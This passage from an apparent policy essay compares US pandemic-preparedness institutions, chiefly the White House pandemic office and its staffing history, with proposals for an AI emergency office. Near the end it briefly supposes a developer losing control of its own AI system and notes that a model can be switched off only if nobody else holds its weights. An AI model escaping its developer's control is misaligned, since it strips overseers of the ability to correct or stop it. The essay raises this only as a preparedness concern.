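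Operation Warp Speed is evidence that the government could improvise part of its response to an AI emergency, because officials can arrange money, contracts and leadership in weeks. But the program also relied on years of earlier coronavirus research, which officials could not have arranged in that time. The closest equivalent to that research in AI is the science of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is still young.

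### The White House pandemic office

To prevent a repeat of the 2018 merger, Congress passed a law in 2022 creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which a president could not abolish alone. The White House launched the office in July 2023, and its first director, Paul Friedrichs, started on 7 August, according to AABB (2023). Even a small office with a clear legal basis took more than seven months to get a director. TIME reported that the office cost about $2 million a year to run.

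TIME also noted that President Trump could still deprive the office of resources, and something close to that happened. Goodman reported for CNN in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that the new administration had left the office unstaffed, though it once had about 20 people. Think Global Health says all the remaining staff had gone by the end of June 2025 and considers this a breach of the administration's legal duty to maintain the office.

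Accounts differ on whether the office had a leader in those months. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the administration had appointed the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker to lead it. Think Global Health calls this a common press mistake and says Parker worked at the National Security Council instead. Parker resigned that July, and the office stayed empty for about a year.

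In July 2026, during outbreaks that included Ebola in Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the office. She was its only staff member, compared with 15 in 2024 by NOTUS's count. The administration also appointed a biosecurity specialist to the National Security Council, and a White House spokesperson said that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. Former officials respected both appointees but thought two people were far too few. A 2025 order had required new rules within months on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but the rules were still unfinished a year later. One of the former officials blamed the delay on staff turnover.

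Although the law did not protect the office's staff, it kept the office in existence, so the White House could restart it with one appointment and without a new law. The office's playbook for outbreaks had also survived, because staff passed it to the National Security Council before they left.

Money from Congress doesn't guarantee staff either. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) describes programmes on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention that Congress still funds but that lack the people to run them. Democrats say this is illegal, but Freeman and Jacobs found that staffing decisions are hard to challenge in court. Similarly, the bill to establish CAISI in law could not ensure that a future president hired anyone to work there.

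### A pandemic office for AI

Some writers have proposed the pandemic office as a model for AI. Akash Wasil wrote *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* for Georgetown Security Studies Review while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force. Wasil objected that the order told agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but gave them no plan for what to do if they found one. Wasil recommended an AI office that, like the pandemic office, would look for threats that no agency covered, clarify each agency's responsibilities, run drills and advise the president directly.

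Drills, clear responsibilities and direct access to the president would have been useful during the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. Drills and clear responsibilities are also cheap. Direct access is harder to guarantee because it depends on whether the president wants the advice. The law gave the pandemic office that access, but two years after it opened, the office had no staff.

Wasil acknowledged that AI differs from disease in important ways. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, and AI threats are more varied. A terrorist's use of a model to design a weapon and a developer's loss of control over its own system might need quite different responses.

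Pandemics, like bank failures, recur in similar enough forms that officials can practise for them. South Korea learned from MERS, practised its response during Zika and was ready when COVID-19 arrived. Governments may get no such practice before a serious AI emergency.

Public health has a trained profession that can expand in an emergency. When South Korea needed more testing laboratories, a medical society trained the laboratory staff, and hospitals already had people used to laboratory work. By contrast, most experts on frontier AI models work for the companies that build them. In the pandemic, companies could also make money by helping, because governments bought their tests and vaccines. An AI company would have much less reason to help if the government wanted to withdraw the company's main product.

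Officials would have an advantage in an AI emergency that they lacked with COVID-19, because a developer can switch off a model, as Anthropic did, provided nobody else has a copy of its weights.
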